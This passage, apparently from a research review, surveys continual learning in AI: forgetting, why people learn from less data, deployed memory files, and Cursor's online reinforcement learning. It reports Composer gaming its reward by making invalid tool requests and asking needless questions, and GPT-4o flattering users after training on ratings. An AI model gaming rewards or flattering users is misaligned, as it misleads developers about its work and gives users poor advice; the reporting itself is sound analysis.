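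This is good evidence that forgetting is manageable over a few stages. But developers choose the data for those stages, can smooth the transitions between them, and can test the model before releasing it. A model that learned continuously from its users would have much less of this protection.

Lampinen also cites evidence that larger models suffer less interference, but recent results are inconsistent. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting raised the loss on old material by as much as 3.1 in a model with 160 million parameters, but only 0.10 in one with 12 billion. On average, this means the small model gave the correct next token about a 22nd of its former probability, and the large one gave it about 10% less. But the large model had received far less new training for its size, and it forgot more when trained further. The paper describes forgetting at scale as "deferred rather than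 absent". *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which larger models forgot more.

The evidence that pretraining reduces forgetting is better. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites work in which larger models forgot less only if they were pretrained. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a large pretrained robot model learned tasks one after another with little forgetting when trained with LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning. Leaving out the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy reinforcement learning brought catastrophic forgetting back.

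Most of the encouraging results with language models come from short series of tasks.

| Experiment | Length of series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 skills | Kept all three |
| SDPO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues | 4 skills | SDPO lost earlier skills, GRPO kept them |
| Memory slots, Lin and colleagues | 1,000 single facts | Old score fell by 11%, or by 71–89% with other methods |
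| Image pairs, Dohare and colleagues | 2,000 tasks | Ordinary networks ended close to a linear model |

The length of the series matters because Palit and colleagues found two kinds of forgetting. One is a sudden collapse, which is often reversible and is mostly what a short series will show. The other is a slow loss of individual facts, which accumulates and so should matter more in a long series. Lampinen therefore seems right about a developer who adds a few skills to a large pretrained model and checks the result. But forgetting could still be the main obstacle for a model that has to learn something new every day for years, and none of these experiments comes close to testing that on a large language model.

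Lampinen thinks the greater weakness is now in cumulative transfer, where each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another one faster, and may also understand the old ones better. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience might suggest.

Some transfer clearly happens, since Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a withheld rule with a small share of the usual data. It is much less certain that transfer keeps building up as a system learns more skills. In another of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, while continuing to practise the old ones. Its earlier learning helped at first, and it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. This advantage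 was gone after 40 kinds, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. The experiments that taught language models a series of skills mainly measured whether old skills survived. To test Lampinen's claim, researchers would also have to measure whether each new skill took fewer examples to learn as the series went on.

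## Proposed explanations of the gap

Researchers have several explanations of why people learn from so little data. Most of these could be true at once, but they don't all explain the same thing. For example, a reason why children need so few words to learn a language may not explain why a chatbot doesn't retain its work from the day before.

### Knowledge that people bring with them

The simplest explanation is that people already know a lot when they start. A learner begins with some idea of how likely each possible answer is, and evidence shifts those probabilities. Bringing the true answer up to even odds takes about 10 bits of evidence if its probability starts at one in a thousand, and about 30 bits if it starts at one in a billion.

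*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by removing familiar cues from a game. Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster, but nobody told them the goal. The researchers changed how the game looked, and in one version how its ladders worked, but kept the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

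| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background hides what the player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the monster | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Background hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
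| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Very general expectations mattered most. People did worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. Many players gave up on the hardest version, so the 20-minute figure probably understates its difficulty.

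That game was too big for the learning algorithms of the time, so the researchers tested an algorithm on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, and 6,500 after the researchers changed its appearance. The algorithm needed about 4 million for each version. In further tests, the algorithm slowed down significantly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network is designed to assume that similar things look alike.

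Prior knowledge matters, but this experiment leaves most of the gap unexplained. Even in the altered small game, the algorithm needed about 600 times as many key presses as people did. If the elevenfold slowdown from the hardest version applied there too, the algorithm would still need about 120 times as many. The players still knew that games have goals and that arrow keys move a character, so the rest of the gap could come from more prior knowledge or from a better way of learning.

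Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

If differences in prior knowledge explain the gap, a model with suitable prior knowledge should learn a new task about as quickly as a person. Pretrained models already have a great deal of prior knowledge, yet they need much more training for each additional skill. Prior knowledge can therefore explain the gap only if these models have the wrong kind.

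### Choosing what to test

People also choose what to observe. They try things that will settle what they are unsure about, build up a picture of how the game works, and use it to plan. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA that learns this way:

1. EMPA considers every game it can describe in a simple language, which covers the kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the game ends. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games.
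2. It scores each description by how well it predicts what has happened so far:

   *p(description | observations) ∝ p(observations | description) × p(description)*

3. It looks for two kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and plans a way to bring them together.
4. It searches inside the most probable description for a sequence of moves that wins.

Although there are very many possible games, identifying one takes only about 125 bits of information. Ten kinds of object form only 45 different pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen collisions can reveal most of the rules.

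The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in which every object was a plain coloured block. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and better than theirs on about two thirds. A standard deep-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. EMPA failed completely at many games when its planned experiments were replaced with random exploration.

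EMPA had a big advantage, however, because its hypotheses about each game were written in a subset of the language used to write the games, so they included the right answer from the start. It also received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. The results show that suitable prior knowledge, deliberate testing and planning are together enough to reach human efficiency in these games. Deliberate testing contributes separately from prior knowledge, since random exploration failed even with the same knowledge.

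A learner with a model of its environment should also cope well when the goal changes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice. An agent that has only learned which moves earned points would have to start learning again.

Deep-learning systems can use models of their environment too. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft by practising only in a learned simulation, never in the real game. But it learned the simulation from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, far more than a person would need.

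### Fast and slow memory

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain needs two learning systems because no single learning speed suits every purpose. In their theory, called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly and keeps them separate, while the cortex learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then replays its memories, mixed with older ones, so that the cortex can absorb them without losing what it learned before.

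Suppose you keep an estimate of your commute time and shift it part of the way towards the time of each new trip. If you shift it halfway, one unusual delay of an hour adds 30 minutes to the estimate. If you shift it by 1%, the delay adds less than a minute, but after you move house, 20 trips take the estimate only 18% of the way to the new average. A fast memory solves this problem by storing those 20 trips and replaying each one 20 times in mixed order, which takes the slow estimate about 98% of the way.

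Studies of the brain support parts of the theory. People with damage to the hippocampus have trouble forming new memories and often lose recent ones while keeping older ones, as you would expect if the cortex gradually took over storing them. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that sleeping rats reactivate patterns of brain activity that occurred when they were in places they had just visited.

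In a language model, the context window resembles the fast system and the weights resemble the slow one, but information doesn't move between them unless a developer arranges it. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen calls this boundary artificial. He thinks it might be enough to have models write notes, retrieve them and later train on them, but that models may instead need several learning systems that work together across all timescales.

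*Latent learning* (2025) adds that a learner can flexibly reuse experiences it has stored. For example, a model affected by the reversal curse can read the answer if the software retrieves the original sentence.

This theory predicts that a model with both kinds of memory, and regular replay between them, would keep improving over a long series of tasks. It is less convincing as an explanation of learning from few examples. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They had severe trouble remembering daily events but attended ordinary schools and reached low-average to average levels of language and factual knowledge. This suggests that people can learn a great deal without a good memory for individual events, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the damage was only partial.

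### Better learning rules from evolution

Evolution may have supplied efficient learning rules, which would fit in the genome. These might be innate rewards such as curiosity, a schedule for when different parts of the brain learn, or rules that direct attention. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that a newborn's preference for faces is little more than a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. Such a simple rule could give a baby years of useful social experience.

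Curiosity rewards do help AI systems. In the small game that Dubey and colleagues used, a standard algorithm hadn't come close to finishing after 10 million steps, while one with an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict finished in 4 million. But people needed only 3,000 key presses. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which also had rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a benchmark, but it needed tens of billions of frames for the hardest one.

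Another possibility is that the brain adjusts its connections in a better way than the gradient methods used to train models. Nobody knows how the brain does this. The biologically realistic methods that researchers have proposed generally don't beat gradient methods on large models, though that may be because computer chips suit gradient methods better.

Developers could search for better rules by imitating evolution. If *φ* stands for everything a learner starts with, including its learning rules, the search looks for

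*the φ that minimises L(a whole lifetime of learning from φ)*

where *L* measures how badly the learner did. Each lifetime gives the search only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect such a search to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of pieces of data, which makes at least a trillion in total.

An undiscovered rule can account for any gap, which weakens this explanation. To support it, someone would have to find a compact rule that adds no knowledge of particular tasks but greatly reduces the data needed for many unrelated ones. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated for web text is a small step in that direction.

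### Imitating the results of learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap exists because pretraining imitates people who have already done their learning. The model picks up much of what they knew, but not the process that turned them from beginners into experts.

Byrnes gives the example of an agent like the deep Q-network, which starts out very bad at the Atari game Breakout and improves over a million changes to its weights. Suppose developers train a second network to predict the agent's next move throughout this process, then freeze the second network's weights. To learn as the agent did, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing any weights of its own. Byrnes thinks this is impossible for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, even if it can write out long chains of reasoning.

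There is good evidence that learning within the context window is real learning, at least on a small scale. Garg's network, described earlier, estimated new linear functions about as well as standard statistical methods. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. Byrnes accepts that fixed weights can imitate a few learning steps.

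Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind got closer to his example in the same year. They trained a transformer on records of other agents learning, and it then improved at new tasks by trial and error with its weights fixed. The tasks were simple, and Byrnes is reluctant to accept the result as presented.

Current language models are trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts as well as by imitation. If a task requires exploring something unfamiliar, reinforcement learning can reward the ability to learn. In 2023 DeepMind reported that an agent called AdA, which had practised on a vast range of three-dimensional tasks, adapted to new ones about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights.

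The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far this kind of learning can go. Byrnes predicts that a model couldn't understand, criticise and extend a wholly new science from a textbook in its context window, and says that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a teenager becomes a world expert. That seems plausible, but nobody has run a comparable test on a current model. His argument gives reason to doubt that longer context windows are enough, but it leaves open whether neural networks could learn continually by repeatedly training on their own discoveries, which would change their weights.

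### Learning managed by engineers

Dupoux and colleagues think that different kinds of learning are too separate in AI systems, and that engineers make too many decisions for the systems. They divide learning into three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns by acting and seeing the results, as in reinforcement learning. System M selects which of the two to use, and on what data.

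System A can learn from enormous amounts of data, but it can't select what to observe next and has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B can test causes directly but needs a great many attempts. Combining them could work better, because A can predict the results of actions before B tries them, and B can collect the observations that A would learn most from.

System M would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors. A toddler with a new toy may press its buttons at random, watch another child use it, or follow an adult's instructions, and can switch between these at any time. During sleep, the brain largely shuts out the senses and stops the body from moving while it replays memories. In AI development, engineers do System M's job by gathering the data, deciding when to switch from prediction to reinforcement learning, and starting over when the results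 are poor.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from child development. At six months, babies can tell individual monkeys' faces apart, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces, which they learn by observation. Babies learn to walk mainly by trial and error, and at first they don't try to copy how adults move. Dupoux and colleagues call their system a blueprint and didn't build or test it. They think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away.

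Proposed comparisons include how many attempts people and AI systems need to learn a new video game, and how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language. A system with all three parts should do well on both, especially when its environment keeps changing.

Dupoux and colleagues say that models learn essentially nothing once deployed. This is true of the models' weights, but it leaves out what models learn in context. Dupoux and colleagues also acknowledge that a system with more control over its own learning would be harder to keep to its intended goals, which is an advantage of controlling its learning from outside.

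### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that no amount of training before release could be enough. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), their "big world hypothesis" holds that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. They expect this to remain true as computers improve. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from this that an agent has to keep choosing what to take in, retain and discard.

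Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of the chance of rain. It rains on 90% of days in the wet season and 10% in the dry season, and the seasons are equally long. The best fixed estimate is 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. An agent that keeps adjusting its estimate can stay near 90% in one season and 10% in the other, with an error not much above 0.09. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver similarly showed in 2007 that an agent can benefit from continued learning even in a world whose rules never change.

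A larger agent could store both numbers and wouldn't need to relearn them. In the opposing view, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues called the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, models trained on different data converge on a shared description of reality. If so, enough varied training might prepare a model for almost anything. But a model can't infer from general knowledge that a particular company stores electronics prices in cents, so Sutton and Javed seem right about facts of that kind.

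In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", since any simulator is much simpler than the world. They have a commercial interest in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

The size of the world is a good reason for a model to keep learning after release, but it doesn't explain why people need fewer examples than models do. It also doesn't mean the model's weights have to change. A model with fixed weights can estimate the chance of rain from last week's weather if the relevant history fits in its context window.

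### What the 2026 games change

In 2026, models with fixed weights began to match people at working out small, unfamiliar games. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on the type of game that EMPA plays. The models received only colours, positions, scores and results, plus some general hints about such games. For seven of the eight, the distribution of steps before a first win was closer to people's than EMPA's was, although the models lacked EMPA's built-in game language.

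This supports the idea that prior knowledge explains much of human efficiency, provided that pretraining counts as prior knowledge. It weakens the stronger claim that a learner needs innate or hand-built concepts of objects and goals. People still did better, solving 75% of levels compared with 65% for the best model, though the time limits differed. They also took a median of 32 steps to win a level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one. This was less common in larger models of one family and almost absent in the other family.

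Botos and colleagues also found that the language models' internal states predicted players' brain activity far better than those of agents trained on the games did. But they recorded the language models' states before the models had reasoned or acted, so the match doesn't show that models and people learn in the same way.

Deliberate testing and planning still seem important, but models can now do both. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Software that enforces this way of working can still help, as Zeng and colleagues found with Schema.

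The quality of the language model also matters. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), similar software fully solved 15 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) cautions that a program that simulates the game takes time and memory to maintain, and that an inaccurate one can lead to bad plans.

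The results also create a problem for a test that Dupoux and colleagues proposed in March, which measures how quickly a system learns a new video game. By September, Astra was using fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels, even though engineers still controlled its training.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Effect of the 2026 game results |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Quick learning of a new task | Strengthened, if pretraining counts |
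| Deliberate testing and planning | Few actions in a new environment | Weakened as a difference between people and models |
| Fast and slow memory | Improvement from one session to the next | Untouched |
| Evolved learning rules | Little data needed from birth | Untouched |
| Imitation of finished learning | Years of building new knowledge | Weakened for short tasks, otherwise untouched |
| Learning managed by engineers | Dependence on developers for training | Weakened for new games, otherwise untouched |
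| A world too large to learn | The need to learn after release | Untouched |

The games leave much untested because players never have to remember anything the next day or give up a belief that has stopped being true. The success of heavily trained models also doesn't show whether a better learning rule would have made that training unnecessary.

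## What deployed systems learn from use

By December 2026, the leading chatbots and coding assistants could carry some information from one visit to the next. They did this by changing what went into the context window. The weights normally stayed the same until the company released a new version.

### What the product remembers

The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the usual methods for carrying information from one session to the next. Claude and ChatGPT summarise a user's conversations into a lasting profile, and the software inserts this profile at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents begin every session by reading a project file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which serves the same purpose as a company's instructions to new staff.

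If someone adds a line about electronics prices to a shared file, it reaches the agents of every colleague who uses that file, which is faster than telling each new employee. But the line takes up room in every session, even those unrelated to prices.

Irrelevant notes can also distract a model. *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, always brings up a stored note about apples, while Claude ignores it. This is an informal observation, but it fits the controlled tests of memory systems described earlier. The author also thinks newer models use their notes better.

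### The slow route into the next model

Users can still affect the weights of a later model. The company collects the conversations and ratings it has permission to use, selects the useful ones, and includes them in the training data for its next version. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. A correction a user makes in March might therefore influence a model released in September. That user cannot tell whether it did, and gets the same new model as everyone else.

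Training on user feedback can go wrong, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI later said that the new reward had probably weakened the one that kept flattery in check.

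This episode qualifies Patel's complaint that almost none of the computing power used to serve users improves the models, because some of what users do affects the models' weights. But a thumbs-up mostly shows the company that someone liked an answer, and it contains very little information about how that person's job works.

### Updates every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a much faster feedback loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept.

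The difficulty is that a wrong suggestion is worse than none, because it interrupts the programmer. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion below that point. Developers don't need to train a separate program to predict acceptance.

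For each suggestion, training moves the weights in the direction

*reward × gradient of ln(probability the model gave to that suggestion)*

and averages this over many suggestions. Accepted ones become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is training, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

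The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a useful but fairly narrow improvement for users.

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

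1. The software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users.

The main attraction of learning from use is that the users are real. Cursor can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer for a model to practise on, but simulating the programmer is much harder.

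In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many updates produced these changes. If the first figure is a relative change, a user who kept 100 edits before would now keep about 102. The gains are useful for a product with many users, but a single user probably wouldn't notice them in a week's work.

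Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

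Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and will object. This argument holds for broken code but is weaker for behaviour that users like or don't notice. Cursor caught the excess of questions through its own monitoring, and with GPT-4o the users' approval was part of the problem.

This learning from use changes the weights, but it isn't much like an employee learning a job. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests during one update. Composer uses billions of tokens per update, and by Patel's count two billion is ten human lifetimes of language. All users also share the updated model, so Composer can learn what programmers in general want but is unlikely to learn that one company stores some of its prices in cents. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to how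 an employee learns.

The method also needs quick feedback. Most Composer users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. As agents take on longer jobs, users will respond less often, but each response will give more information about whether the whole job succeeded.

### Why companies don't update every copy

If Cursor can update one shared model several times a day, a company could in principle update a separate copy for each customer. One reason not to is the cost of serving those copies. A server can answer many people at once because they all use the same weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights would prevent this. Small LoRA corrections reduce the problem but don't remove it. The essay predicts that the first uses of continual learning will be updates that a company computes in advance and shares among many customers, as Cursor does.

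Most work also provides very little training signal. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that current methods do best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A court case or an election happens once, and the result may take months. Cursor compensates by averaging over an enormous number of short, similar interactions, but a single customer doesn't produce enough of them.

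An update can also make a model worse, even when it is a major release. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest leading model, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but a company can hear thousands of opinions about a single version and restore the old version for everyone. If a million customers each had a different model, a complaint from one would reveal little about the rest, and testing every model each night at $10 per run would cost $10 million.

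Privacy is easier to protect when information is kept in notes, because a user can read a note and delete it. Removing one person's information from a model's weights is much harder. Models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, and in 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 this way. A model trained on one customer's files could leak them to another customer.

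Some users would also corrupt a model on purpose. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter, but in 2016 users got it to post racist messages less than a day after its release. Transformer makes the same point about current models, and argues that even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its original training if it updated often enough.

The last reason is that a safety test applies to the version that was tested. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, the earlier tests may no longer be valid. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, notes that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. According to a column in Mint, regulations that use training compute or parameter count as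 a proxy for capability could miss a small model that became much more capable in use.

Companies face costs and have difficulty getting a usable training signal, so the columnist's claim that safety is probably all that holds them back seems too strong. Fixed weights are also less of a safeguard than the columnist implies. Liang and colleagues found that an agent's own notes could raise its rate of unsafe actions from almost none to a majority of cases, with no change to its weights. Testing a model without its memory therefore doesn't cover the product people use. Cursor's example shows that a company can test every update if it has only one model to test, though five hours leaves little time for the safety testing that a major release gets.

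### One user's hundred hours

In the best-known account of this from a user, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show. He wanted language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him a passage at a time. He rated the results 5 out of 10, even though these are short, text-only tasks that should suit a language model.

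Patel's main complaint was that the AI tools didn't improve with feedback. He could keep adjusting their standing instructions, but they improved far less than his human editors, who had noticed for themselves many small things about what he and his audience liked. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

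He did see learning within a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them, its suggestions became good. By the next session, the model had lost this sense of his style. Summaries didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned either. After condensing a long session, Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

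The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's particular problem, but that no company had turned this into an easy product. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree. He also thought that other problems held models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, he thought they mostly failed because they were bad agents or got confused.

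If Greenblatt is right, the AI systems Patel used lacked a feature more than an ability. Neither reports trying the fine-tuning. Patel objects that nobody had to design a training programme for his editors, and this fairly describes how they differ from the AI systems, even if the fine-tuning would have worked.

Patel's account is good evidence that a keen and well-informed user could work hard and still get no lasting improvement from the models of mid-2025. It doesn't show how common this was or whether it is still true. Because he built the tools and rated the results himself, we can't tell whether the models failed to learn, the tools were badly designed, or his taste was hard to put into words.

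Positive anecdotes, by contrast, can overstate how much an assistant has learned from use. Someone who feels that an assistant has got to know them over six months may have received a better model. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, mentions four new versions of Gemini in recent months. The user has probably also become better at asking for what they want. A fair test would repeat the paired runs of Continual Learning Bench on real work, with the model version held fixed and judges who don't know which copy had the notes.

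### The forecasts

Asked about Patel's essay a few weeks after it appeared, Dario Amodei said in Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) that there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He argued that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and reinforcement learning had largely dealt with it. He also argued that models already learn within the context window, and he saw nothing in principle to stop a window from holding 100 million words. (The windows of one to two million tokens that Transformer reported early in 2026 hold about 1% of that.) He also suggested training in two loops, an inner one for learning within an episode and an outer one for learning across episodes.

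Amodei thought the outcome mattered less than Patel did. He said that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never read a new textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

His colleague Sholto Douglas was more definite, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, and expected a broken early version first. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that he gave even odds of this by the end of 2028. In the scenario, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, and more and more of the data comes from real work.

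Cursor's updates already fit that description, for one product and one kind of work. Elsewhere, at the start of December 2026, developers were still delivering improvements in numbered or named releases, including GPT-6.2 Astra and the new versions of Gemini. In August, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) still described models that learn lastingly from their work as a future development.

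The Rio Times describes a November blog post by researchers at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably released an ability the model already had. In the preprint on a model that edited its own weights, the model submitted only three edits across eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions of it either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast, but the trillion-parameter learner he and Javed describe there is still a target for their company.

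Douglas's forecast looks wrong if it meant a widely available model that learns from its work and stores what it learns in its weights. It looks better if notes, skill files and long context windows count, since these had all become ordinary parts of coding products. Even then, the results in Continual Learning Bench make "satisfying" hard to defend. Amodei's remark is harder to score because it had no date. The results from MIT and Cursor suggest that some parts of the problem are easier than they seemed in 2025, though neither shows one system learning a series of new jobs.

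How companies train their models is a clue to whether they expect them to learn on the job soon. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that if models were about to do so, there would be no point in training them in advance to use a web browser or Excel. Companies have continued to train models in advance. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Moonshot model as Composer 2, and credits the improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

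Amodei answers this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026. He says the practice tasks are meant to be varied enough for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill, and that models generalised in this way when developers moved from training on narrow collections of text to training on the whole web. On this view, the training in advance makes a model good at learning within its context window. The games of 2026 support this last point.

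## Automating software the model was not trained on

If Amodei is right that varied practice generalises, a well-trained model should be able to handle software it was not trained on. A lot of office automation depends on this, because companies use a huge variety of software, much of it built in-house and unknown to outsiders.

The question is whether a model can operate any application through its interface, clicking and typing as an office worker does, and whether it can change any codebase (a program's full source code), including private ones that no AI company has seen.

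### Patel's argument

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that current models lack this general ability. He has three premises:

1. People don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use. They learn a new one when a job requires it.
2. AI companies buy practice environments to train their models on particular programs.
3. This training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

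He concludes that the companies themselves expect models to go on generalising poorly, and that human-level AI is therefore not imminent.

Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that another lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next task is different again. Someone would have to build a new training pipeline each time, whereas an employer can simply tell a person what to look for.

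The first premise is roughly right but overstated, because people do train for particular programs. Most of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use by XLANG Lab and collaborators, came from annotators who first had to watch YouTube tutorials, read the official documentation and experiment with the software. But people need little such training, and they start with useful expectations. Anyone who has used one spreadsheet program expects the next one to have formulas and an undo command, though models have read about these things too.

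Good evidence supports the second premise. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites reports that OpenAI paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI trained its November model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. But following whatever template a user supplies is a fairly general skill, so not all of this training is the narrow kind Patel describes.

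The third premise is the weakest, because training in advance can be worth the money even if a model can learn on the job. Patel grants that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and terminals once for everyone, but he replies that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. To judge that reply, we need to know how well models already handle unfamiliar software and what the alternatives cost.

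### Long tasks in real applications

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, find an employee's details in an old report, and react to a new email that arrives while it is working. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

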